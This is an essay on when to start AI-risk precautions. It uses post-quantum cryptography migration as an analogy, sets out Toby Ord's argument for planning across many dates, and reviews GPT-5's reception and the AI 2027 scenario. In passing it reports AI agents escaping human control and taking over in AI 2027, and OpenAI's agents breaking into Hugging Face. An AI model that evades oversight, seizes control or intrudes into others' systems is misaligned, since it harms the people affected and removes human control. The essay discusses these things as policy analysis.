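Governments have done roughly what the inequality recommends. In 2022 the United States set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years from the standard to full use, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. At that pace this one would finish between 2034 and 2044, so to meet the 2035 target, agencies would have to move nearly as fast as in the quickest past changes.

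The White House has since brought forward the deadlines for the most sensitive systems. Its executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), signed in June, requires agencies to change how these systems agree on secret keys by the end of 2030, and how they sign documents and software by the end of 2031. Changing key agreement first fits the inequality. An attacker can store an encrypted secret today and read it later, but can't forge a signature with a quantum computer until one exists, so x is close to zero for most signatures.

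Other governments are doing the same. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, counted official milestones in 24 jurisdictions and found that regulators keep choosing earlier dates. Google aims to finish its migration in 2029. According to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*, a Google policy analyst told congressional staff in November that recent theoretical work could greatly reduce the size of the quantum computer needed to break current encryption. At the same briefing, Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity specialist at a law firm, said that policymakers usually pay for security after an incident, and that "if we do that in this case, we lose". He cited the preparations for the millennium bug as a model, though the warnings about it were probably exaggerated.

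The budget office's memo is designed to limit the cost of acting early. Agencies spend 2026 and 2027 mostly finding where they use vulnerable encryption, then run trials, and move their most sensitive systems to new encryption between 2028 and 2030. Less important systems can wait until 2035. Where possible, agencies switch when they are already replacing equipment. Under the memo, systems should also be able to change to another encryption method with little disruption, in case the new one turns out to be flawed.

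That last request is sensible because early adopters could easily have chosen an insecure method. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a method that had survived several rounds of NIST's competition, in about an hour on a single processor core. An organisation that had built SIKE permanently into its equipment would have had to start again.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI precautions also take time to put in place. Training inspectors, negotiating a treaty or replacing a hospital's old software can take years, and none of it goes faster once the danger is obvious. A model that a developer has published for anyone to download is roughly like the stolen message. Nobody can recall it, so a safeguard introduced later protects people only from later models.

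For most AI precautions, the relevant test is whether they take longer to prepare than the time left before transformative AI arrives. If we knew the arrival date, this test would only identify the precautions that are already too late. When the date is uncertain, it can help show how much waiting reduces the chance of being ready. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and his median is 2038. On his forecast, a programme that takes five years to prepare has about an 80% chance of being ready in time if it starts in 2026. If a government waits until 2033, the programme will be ready in 2038 and the chance falls to 50%. If the programme would be equally useful whenever it was ready in time, waiting loses three-eighths of its expected benefit. In return, the government keeps its money for seven years and may have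 a better idea of what to build.

The comparison fails mainly because cryptographers know the remedy. They have published methods that they believe a quantum computer can't break, and other experts have spent years attacking those methods. An agency can list its systems and count how many it has changed. Nobody has a comparable method for controlling AI much more capable than people. We can't estimate y for a solution that nobody has found, and a law requiring companies to "solve alignment by 2030" would not produce one. The uncertainty is a reason to start early, since the research might take thirty years, but it also makes early researchers more likely to work on the wrong thing.

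AI precautions also face more political opposition. An agency can change its encryption without slowing work on quantum computers, so the people building those computers have no reason to object. Some AI precautions restrict the companies building the technology, and those companies will resist more strongly after a disappointing year makes the danger look remote.

The cryptographic model suits only part of the list. Governments can set deadlines for protecting models against theft, reporting accidents, or fixing the software that AI-assisted attackers might exploit, because people already know how to do these things. They can set a budget and review dates for research on control, but not a deadline for finishing it.

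### Ord's case for planning across many dates

Ord thinks planners shouldn't choose between short and long timelines. His 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims, and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. He chose such a high threshold because most plans need to have had their effect by the time AI reaches it.

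Ord warns policymakers against two ways of misusing such a wide range of dates. One is to choose whichever date is convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as normal because the experts also find it credible that it won't. The other is to wait until the experts agree, which will probably not happen until transformative AI is almost here and only crude responses are possible. Ord has since added that the mayor's town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, and should also begin the earthworks that could divert the lava if it erupts in ten years.

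He therefore thinks governments, universities and charities should do more to prepare for an early arrival, because that is when the world would be least ready. He has the opposite worry about people who already work on AI risk full-time. They may be betting on an early date rather than just hedging against one, and so neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results. His examples are starting research fields and organisations, building movements, doing basic research, writing books, taking a PhD, changing career, training students, and rising through a government or a large institution.

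Such projects can grow for a long time. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give part of their income to effective charities. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord thinks they have done thousands of times as much good as he would have done alone. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AGI might come too soon for it to matter.

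Ord estimates that a new book would take about five years to have an effect. With a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its value. That loss is modest compared with the differences between projects, since one can easily be several times better than the next. On his figures, a project that takes until 2038 loses about half its value. Ord also acknowledges that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes immediate work more valuable and sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time once all this is considered.

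A man who founded a successful charity and wrote a successful book may be too optimistic about long projects, since most new organisations don't grow as his did. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on his examples. Anyone can use their own estimate of a project's chances, as long as they don't treat a 20% chance of being too late as 100%.

### The reply from short timelines

In the forum discussion of Ord's essay, one reader agreed with much of it but still thought most people should concentrate on short timelines. This reader put the chance of fully automated AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, a good deal sooner than Ord expects transformative AI. The reader also argued that people can aim their work more accurately at the near future, because less will have changed, and that they tend to think more concretely about a danger that is close. Early arrival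 is riskier, in the reader's view, and most work achieves more where the risk is higher. Finally, the reader expected work meant for an early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, and thought that work meant for a late arrival tends to carry over less well.

The last point is the most persuasive for practical measures. A good method for detecting that a model is hiding something is worth having in 2028 and probably still worth something in 2035. A campaign built around the current president, or a partnership with whichever company now leads, is less likely to keep its value that long.

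The step from higher risk to greater leverage needs more support. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if AI arrives early and 10% if it arrives late. A research team with little time might remove a hundredth of the early risk, or 0.3 percentage points. If it could remove a twentieth of the late risk, or 0.5 points, it would have more leverage in the safer future. If early and late arrival are equally likely, the team should then focus on late arrival. However, the team's share of the total effort may be larger when time is short, which could reverse the result. People can debate these quantities case by case, and they will differ between a lobbyist and a mathematician.

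As an exception, the reader conceded that the extra years of a long timeline may offer more leverage if a lot of effort should go into making a good future better rather than preventing a disaster. Another participant doubted that AI safety specialists were hedging well even against an early date. This participant thought researchers probably wouldn't solve alignment in time if AI came soon, and so wanted more work on slowing AI down and less on research.

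A missed date should change how much weight each of these views gets. If a reader gave automated AI research a 50% chance of arriving within five years and it doesn't, they have to reassign that probability, and some of it should go to dates far enough away for a PhD or a new institute to be useful. People with Ord's broad forecast would have less to change, because they would already have started some of those projects.

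### The costs of acting too early

People who think advanced AI is far off can accept the points above about lead times and still object that acting early can also do harm. It can waste money on a technology that never appears in the expected form, lock in bad rules, and draw attention away from people whom AI is harming now.

Early work can stay useful after the technology changes, though the worry about waste is reasonable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by safety, taught programs to play simple video games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two attempts they preferred. The same method later helped turn language models, a completely different technology, into usable assistants such as ChatGPT. It also made the products much easier to sell, so a critic could say that it brought the danger closer.

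Outdated rules can do more harm than outdated research because people have to obey them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system would need very little computing power, the most dangerous system of the 2030s could fall far below that threshold while harmless ones exceed it. The European Commission can change the threshold, but companies that have paid to comply may come to like a rule that keeps out smaller rivals, and governments are often slow to repeal rules. A government that expects a long wait should therefore prefer rules it can easily revise, such as duties to report and test, over detailed requirements for one kind of machine.

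The complaint about present harms comes partly from people who want tougher action against AI companies. *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash*, a forum post by an activist, argues that safety researchers have worked closely with the companies while neglecting the communities that AI already harms. The author expects that after a crash, officials and the public will ridicule talk of powerful AI, and specialists who relied on it will have no allies. The author says artists, privacy campaigners and families targeted by deepfakes are already angry, and thinks a crash would be the best time to restrict the companies because it would weaken them. A commenter doubted that a crash would change opinion so dramatically, since people would keep using AI whichever companies failed.

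Some precautions help with both present and future harms. A duty to report accidents covers today's systems, and better security in hospitals protects against criminals as well as rogue AI. But research on controlling superhuman systems doesn't help a teenager whose classmates have made a fake pornographic picture of her. The cost of a precaution should include what the same money could achieve elsewhere. If spending on present harms brings $2 of benefit for every dollar, then a precaution against catastrophe also has to bring at least $2. The research on controlling AI in the table was worth about $2.70 per dollar before the miss and $1.30 after it, so by this stricter standard the government would cut it. It would keep the reports and tests, which would still be worth well over $2 per dollar.

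So the objection is a good argument against expensive measures that are useful only if one particular forecast comes true. It is much weaker against cheap preparations that take a long time, because a government that starts them too early loses only a little money but can't recover the lost time if it starts too late. People who expect long timelines are also relying on a forecast. Someone who says that a programme can wait until 2033 is assuming that powerful AI won't arrive before the programme is ready, and should be able to say how confident they are.

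### Reviewing precautions when a date passes

A government, company or funder could review its precautions in this order:

1. For each precaution, write down which danger it addresses, which years it covers, and what it will cost from now on. Leave out money already spent.
2. Re-estimate the chance of that danger in those years. A missed AGI date may greatly change the figure for an AI takeover before 2030 and hardly change the figure for cyberattacks.
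3. Work out the new benefit, add anything the precaution does about present harms, and compare the total with the best other use of the money. Shrink or end the precautions that no longer pass.
4. For each one that passes, ask how long it takes to prepare and how likely the danger is to arrive while a later start would leave people unprotected. Start now if that loss is bigger than the saving from waiting.
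5. Where the remedy is uncertain, pay for the cheap early stages, such as plans, inventories and trained staff. Write down what evidence would justify the expensive stage, for example a model passing a particular test of dangerous ability.
6. Check whether any rule depends on a technology that has stalled, and rewrite it if so.
7. Set the date of the next review, and hold it earlier if the evidence named in step 5 appears.

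## Two recent cases worked through: GPT-5 and AI 2027

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users were disappointed, and White House officials said that events had disproved the warnings about AI. Four months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. They have since said that the real world is moving more slowly than the scenario. Two examples are too few to settle whether missed promises weaken the case for AI risk in general, and these two overlap. They concern the same few companies in the same year, and one of the White House officials dismissed both.

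### What OpenAI promised and what went wrong

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying the term wasn't useful, as Goldman reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (2025). He had also boasted that GPT-5 felt like a PhD-level expert in every subject and, according to Obsolete, told a podcaster that it made him feel "useless relative to the AI".

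None of these statements promised that GPT-5 would be AGI. The claim about PhD-level expertise concerns a capability, but it is too vague to score. Altman had encouraged people to expect that GPT-5 would be a big step towards AGI, and it was largely this expectation that failed.

The launch itself went badly because of product failures. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* lists a broken router (the software that chooses which version of the model answers a question), tight usage limits and unpopular changes to the model's personality. OpenAI also withdrew all its older models without warning. It brought back GPT-4o after users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

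GPT-5's name made the disappointment worse, because OpenAI had led people to expect that each new number meant a much bigger model trained with far more computing power. GPT-5 wasn't significantly bigger than the models before it, and Transformer suggests that OpenAI would have avoided the bad headlines by giving the name to o3, which it had released in April. Its release didn't test whether much bigger models still bring big improvements, so the reception of GPT-5 doesn't prove that they have stopped doing so.

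### Whether progress had slowed

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch sets the scale by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model of June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. The table shows how fast OpenAI's models improved up to GPT-5, measured from different earlier models.

| Starting point | Points gained by GPT-5 | Time taken | Points per year |
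|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 23.8 | 29 months | 10 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 21.2 | 15 months | 17 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 14.2 | 11 months | 16 |
| o1, December 2024 | 7.3 | 8 months | 11 |
| o3, April 2025 | 2.9 | 4 months | 9 |

Comparing GPT-5 with o3 suggests that progress had slowed to about 9 points a year, while comparing it with o1-preview, one of the first "thinking" models, gives about 16. Both calculations are correct, but the shorter comparison is much less reliable. Epoch's 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so the rate since April could have been between 5 and 15 points a year. That range includes both a marked slowdown and Epoch's trend of 14 points a year since September 2024.

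The table also helps explain why people who followed AI closely were so unimpressed. They had already seen about seven-eighths of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in models with other names. But the total improvement was large. Epoch AI found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, on the tests people cared about in each period. People who had used only GPT-4o could have noticed a difference of 21 points, though the broken router may have hidden some of it.

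Another measure is the "time horizon" used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer reported that GPT-5 fitted METR's existing exponential trend perfectly. In the same week, though, METR warned that agents often wrote working code that nobody could use without tidying it up, because it lacked proper tests or was poorly written. Automatic scoring may therefore make agents look more useful than they are.

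### What happened next

For three months after GPT-5, the top score on Epoch's index hardly changed. In early November 2025 it was 150.3, and the evidence for a slowdown was stronger than in August. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then scored 153.1 on 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 on 11 December. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5. From GPT-5 to Fable 5, the top score rose by about 15 points a year, so the slowdown had not lasted.

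METR's measurements also kept rising. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 214 minutes, or about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March, reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The measurements are good evidence that progress continued into the spring of 2026, but they can't show whether it kept the same pace for the rest of the year.

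Higher scores still don't mean that a model can do a job. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch tested six models, including the top two on its index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. So the users who found GPT-5 no better in daily use may have been right about their own work, even though GPT-5 was better at nearly everything Epoch measured.

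### The claim that the warnings were wrong

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). His full statement, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted, makes a better argument than that slogan. He says that people warning about AI had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. Instead, he says, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were becoming good at different things.

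Epoch's figures support much of this. In August 2025 the best models from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic were within 6 points of one another, which is about five months of progress at the usual rate. The lead then passed to Google, back to OpenAI and on to Anthropic. When Fable 5 took first place, it was less than a point ahead of OpenAI's best model. Nearly a year after Sacks wrote, no company had a large lead.

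But these observations are strong evidence only against the view that a take-off would have started by August 2025. *AI 2027* put it in 2027. Close competition in 2025 is almost as likely if *AI 2027* is right as if Sacks is, so it should barely change anyone's opinion of which is right.

Sacks also thinks competition makes AI safer. He quotes the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expects a balance of power between many combinations of people and AI instead of one dominant machine. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that a single company or government will control everything, which Sacks considers the most likely bad outcome. But it does little to address the third premise of the risk case, that nobody knows how to control powerful AI reliably. If five companies have similar systems and none can control them, an accident could happen at any of the five. Sacks also welcomes open models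 that offer 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost, but that combination makes them attractive to criminals too.

His most relevant point about control is that AI models couldn't set their own goals and needed people to prompt them repeatedly and check the results. A system like that is much less likely to escape control. But developers were trying to reduce this dependence, and the longer time horizons METR measured suggest they were succeeding, at least on tasks a computer can score.

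Sacks did add that the race was changing fast and the situation "could change". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, was less careful, calling the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong", according to Obsolete. He was right if "imminent" meant that GPT-5 itself would be AGI, but a single model couldn't disprove a forecast of AGI within five or ten years when that period had only just begun.

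People who admired GPT-5 could also think that the warnings looked weaker. A writer at the economics blog Marginal Revolution was "quite pleased" with the model but agreed with Sacks that it counted against the more extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive. Steady improvement is only weak evidence that progress will always be gradual, though, because people who expect a sudden take-off usually expect steady improvement until it begins.

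The writer Rohit Krishnan (not the White House adviser) also thought GPT-5 was amazing. In Freethink, he pointed to the lack of harm. Some governments had set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model because they thought bigger models could be too dangerous. Developers had since passed one of these thresholds without a catastrophe, even with models that anyone can download. That is a fair objection to anyone who predicted disaster at that threshold, but a threshold can also be a sensible place to start checking. His evidence is also out of date, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than a year after GPT-5 came out.

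The White House became more worried about AI in 2026, even though AGI hadn't arrived. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Donald Trump had revoked the previous government's safety-testing order on the first day of his second term. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding ways to break into computers, officials decided that it posed a national security risk and opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. This shows why doubts about AGI weren't a good enough reason to stop testing models, though it doesn't show that Sriram Krishnan was wrong about AGI.

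### What the people giving the warnings said

In December 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published interviews by Garrison Lovely, the journalist who runs Obsolete, with 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Helen Toner, Kokotajlo and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun. Lovely asked whether GPT-5 and the talk of a bubble had changed their views.

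Most said their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the past year. "Thank God we have more time," said the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish, which is the response Kelsey Piper had recommended a year earlier. But they remained convinced that AGI was possible and extremely dangerous, and were frustrated that officials were using the disappointment to argue against regulation. Lovely saw their relief and frustration as nearly contradictory. They seem compatible to me, since someone can be glad of extra time and still be annoyed that governments aren't using it.

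The interviewees' confidence is weak evidence that the danger is real. Lovely chose some of the movement's best-known figures, and someone who had quietly lost interest in AI risk would be unlikely to be among them. Their longer timelines are more informative because, in adopting them, the interviewees admitted that their critics were partly right. Slightly longer timelines should make them slightly less worried about the next few years, which is consistent with what most of them said.

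Stuart Russell's reply, that the case "isn't about imminence", doesn't cover advocates such as Aschenbrenner, who had made early dates central to their argument. Toner addressed the date directly, telling Lovely that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on it. By that standard, GPT-5 would have made much difference only if it had moved the earliest plausible date for AGI back by decades.

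### A careful judgement in August 2025

Sacks and Krishnan are easy to criticise now, with another year of results. Nobody could look up GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, because the index wasn't introduced until October. But METR's trend and GPT-5's individual test scores were public, and commentators had already pointed out that GPT-5 wasn't a much bigger model.

A hypothetical reader gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 60% chance of arriving later and a 20% chance of never arriving. At first she hears only that GPT-5 is a letdown. She thinks a letdown had a 30% chance if AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance otherwise. Her probability that AGI arrives by then should fall from 20% to 11%.

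Then she learns that OpenAI hadn't made the model much bigger and that the model was still on METR's trend. A disappointing reception now seems fairly likely to her even if AGI is two years away, so she raises that probability from 30% to 50%. With this change, her estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 falls only from 20% to 17%, and her estimate of the chance that AGI ever arrives falls from 80% to just over 79%.

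The numbers are invented, but the example shows how much depends on finding out why a product disappointed people. The judge could also have concluded that she should trust Altman's descriptions of unreleased models less, and that OpenAI's next launch would be a better test if it used much more computing power. A small drop like hers gave governments no reason to abandon any precaution that was clearly worth taking.

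She could not have known that the top score would rise by 12 points in the next ten months. The case for a long plateau was arguable, and for a few weeks in the autumn it looked quite good, but it was a mistake to treat the plateau as proven.

### What AI 2027 described

*AI 2027* tells a dated story in which an invented American company, OpenBrain, trains a series of AI agents, each better than the last at AI research. China steals one of OpenBrain's most powerful models, which makes the race between the two countries worse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo called such a theft "quite plausible", since industrial espionage happens all the time. In 2027 AI takes over programming, and progress then accelerates so quickly that people can no longer supervise it properly. In one ending AI takes control and wipes out humanity. In the other, governments step in, agree on limits and keep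 AI systems understandable enough to control.

AI 2027 gives a date for automated programming, describes how that would lead to superintelligence, and predicts that the superintelligence will be hard to control. As of December 2026, only the early part of its timetable can be checked, since 2027 hasn't started.

The authors graded that early part themselves, first judging that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace and later raising the figure to about 75%. The scenario reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, about 33 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would take 51 months, until mid-2029, and at 75% they would take 44 months, until around the end of 2028.

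That calculation assumes that everything is late by the same proportion, which is doubtful. If the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research is weaker than AI 2027 predicts, the later stages could be much slower than 65% of the predicted pace, or never happen. If the loop is as strong as predicted, a slow start would delay the acceleration without preventing it. Grades for 2025 and 2026 mostly cover the period before the loop is supposed to matter, so they are good evidence about when the acceleration would start but much weaker evidence about the loop itself. It would also be better if someone other than the authors did the grading.

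### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The authors' forecasts changed more than the grades alone would explain. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reports that their update at the turn of the year put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. A pace of 65% explains only a delay to 2029. Some of the remaining gap exists because Kokotajlo's median was already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. The rest must come from a change in how the authors expected progress to unfold.

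They moved their dates earlier again in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. The median of 2030 that Toby Ord quotes for Kokotajlo also dates from 2026.

If a forecaster's dates only move later, readers can predict the next delay and should correct for it in advance. Dates that move in both directions look more like an honest response to evidence. But a central date that can shift by several years within months is too unstable to plan around, whichever way it last moved.

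Gary Marcus had complained from the beginning that people took the scenario too seriously. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he calls it a work of fiction and points out that Vice President Vance had mentioned it and *The New York Times* had praised it. By his account, Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled. Anyone who changed their view of AI policy because they thought 2027 was the likely date should now reverse at least part of that change.

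Kokotajlo's earlier record is a reason not to dismiss him altogether. eWeek credits a blog post he wrote in 2021 with anticipating the rapid spread of chatbots and the practice of using more computing power on each answer. But one good forecast doesn't establish how reliable his probabilities are.

Other critics doubt the later parts of the scenario. Malcolm Murray, who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, told eWeek that AI would need far more practical skill for it to happen, and that institutions, infrastructure and politics slow everything down. Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher in Brussels, said that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into a military that has developed over decades. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, these objections would still apply if the scenario were on schedule.

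### Evidence from costs and from other forecasters

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that if AI were starting to improve itself, each advance should need less human effort and less money. Instead, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over much of that time, the yearly improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

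The exam is a bad choice for this purpose because the best models were already scoring around 90% by 2025, so a gain of 16 points was no longer possible. Epoch built its index partly because leading models had become too capable for individual tests to measure their progress. El Louadi's graph also shows no sudden acceleration, but he calculated its line from the growth in computing power, using a formula that makes performance improve smoothly with that growth. The graph would not have shown an acceleration even if AI had begun to find better training methods by itself.

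His stronger point is that no AI system had kept improving itself without human direction by November 2025. He wants this to make readers more sceptical about catastrophe in the near term. It should, but only a little, because the scenario he criticises also has rising costs and human researchers in charge until 2027. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, so his evidence is less current.

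Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling every year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If steady progress needs spending to grow like that, forecasters who expect it to continue into the 2030s at least have to explain who will pay for the computing, or why AI will by then have made progress cheaper.

Forecasters outside the project generally expect AGI later than it arrives in the scenario. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first fully general system, both later than superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*.

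The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, so the chance by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%). The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so dangerous systems could arrive well before AGI does by this definition. Its experts have also underestimated AI progress on tests.

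These forecasts suggest that 2027, and even 2030, is too early to be the expected date for AGI. They are still a poor reason to stop preparing, because a 40% chance by 2050 meets Toner's standard that AGI be possible within 30 years.

eWeek reports that OpenAI's internal goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Altman has admitted that the company may fail. If nothing close to one exists by then, that will count against short timelines much more than GPT-5 did, because the *AI 2027* scenario depends on AI being able to automate AI research. If OpenAI does build one and AI research still doesn't speed up much, people who expect a sudden take-off will have to explain why.
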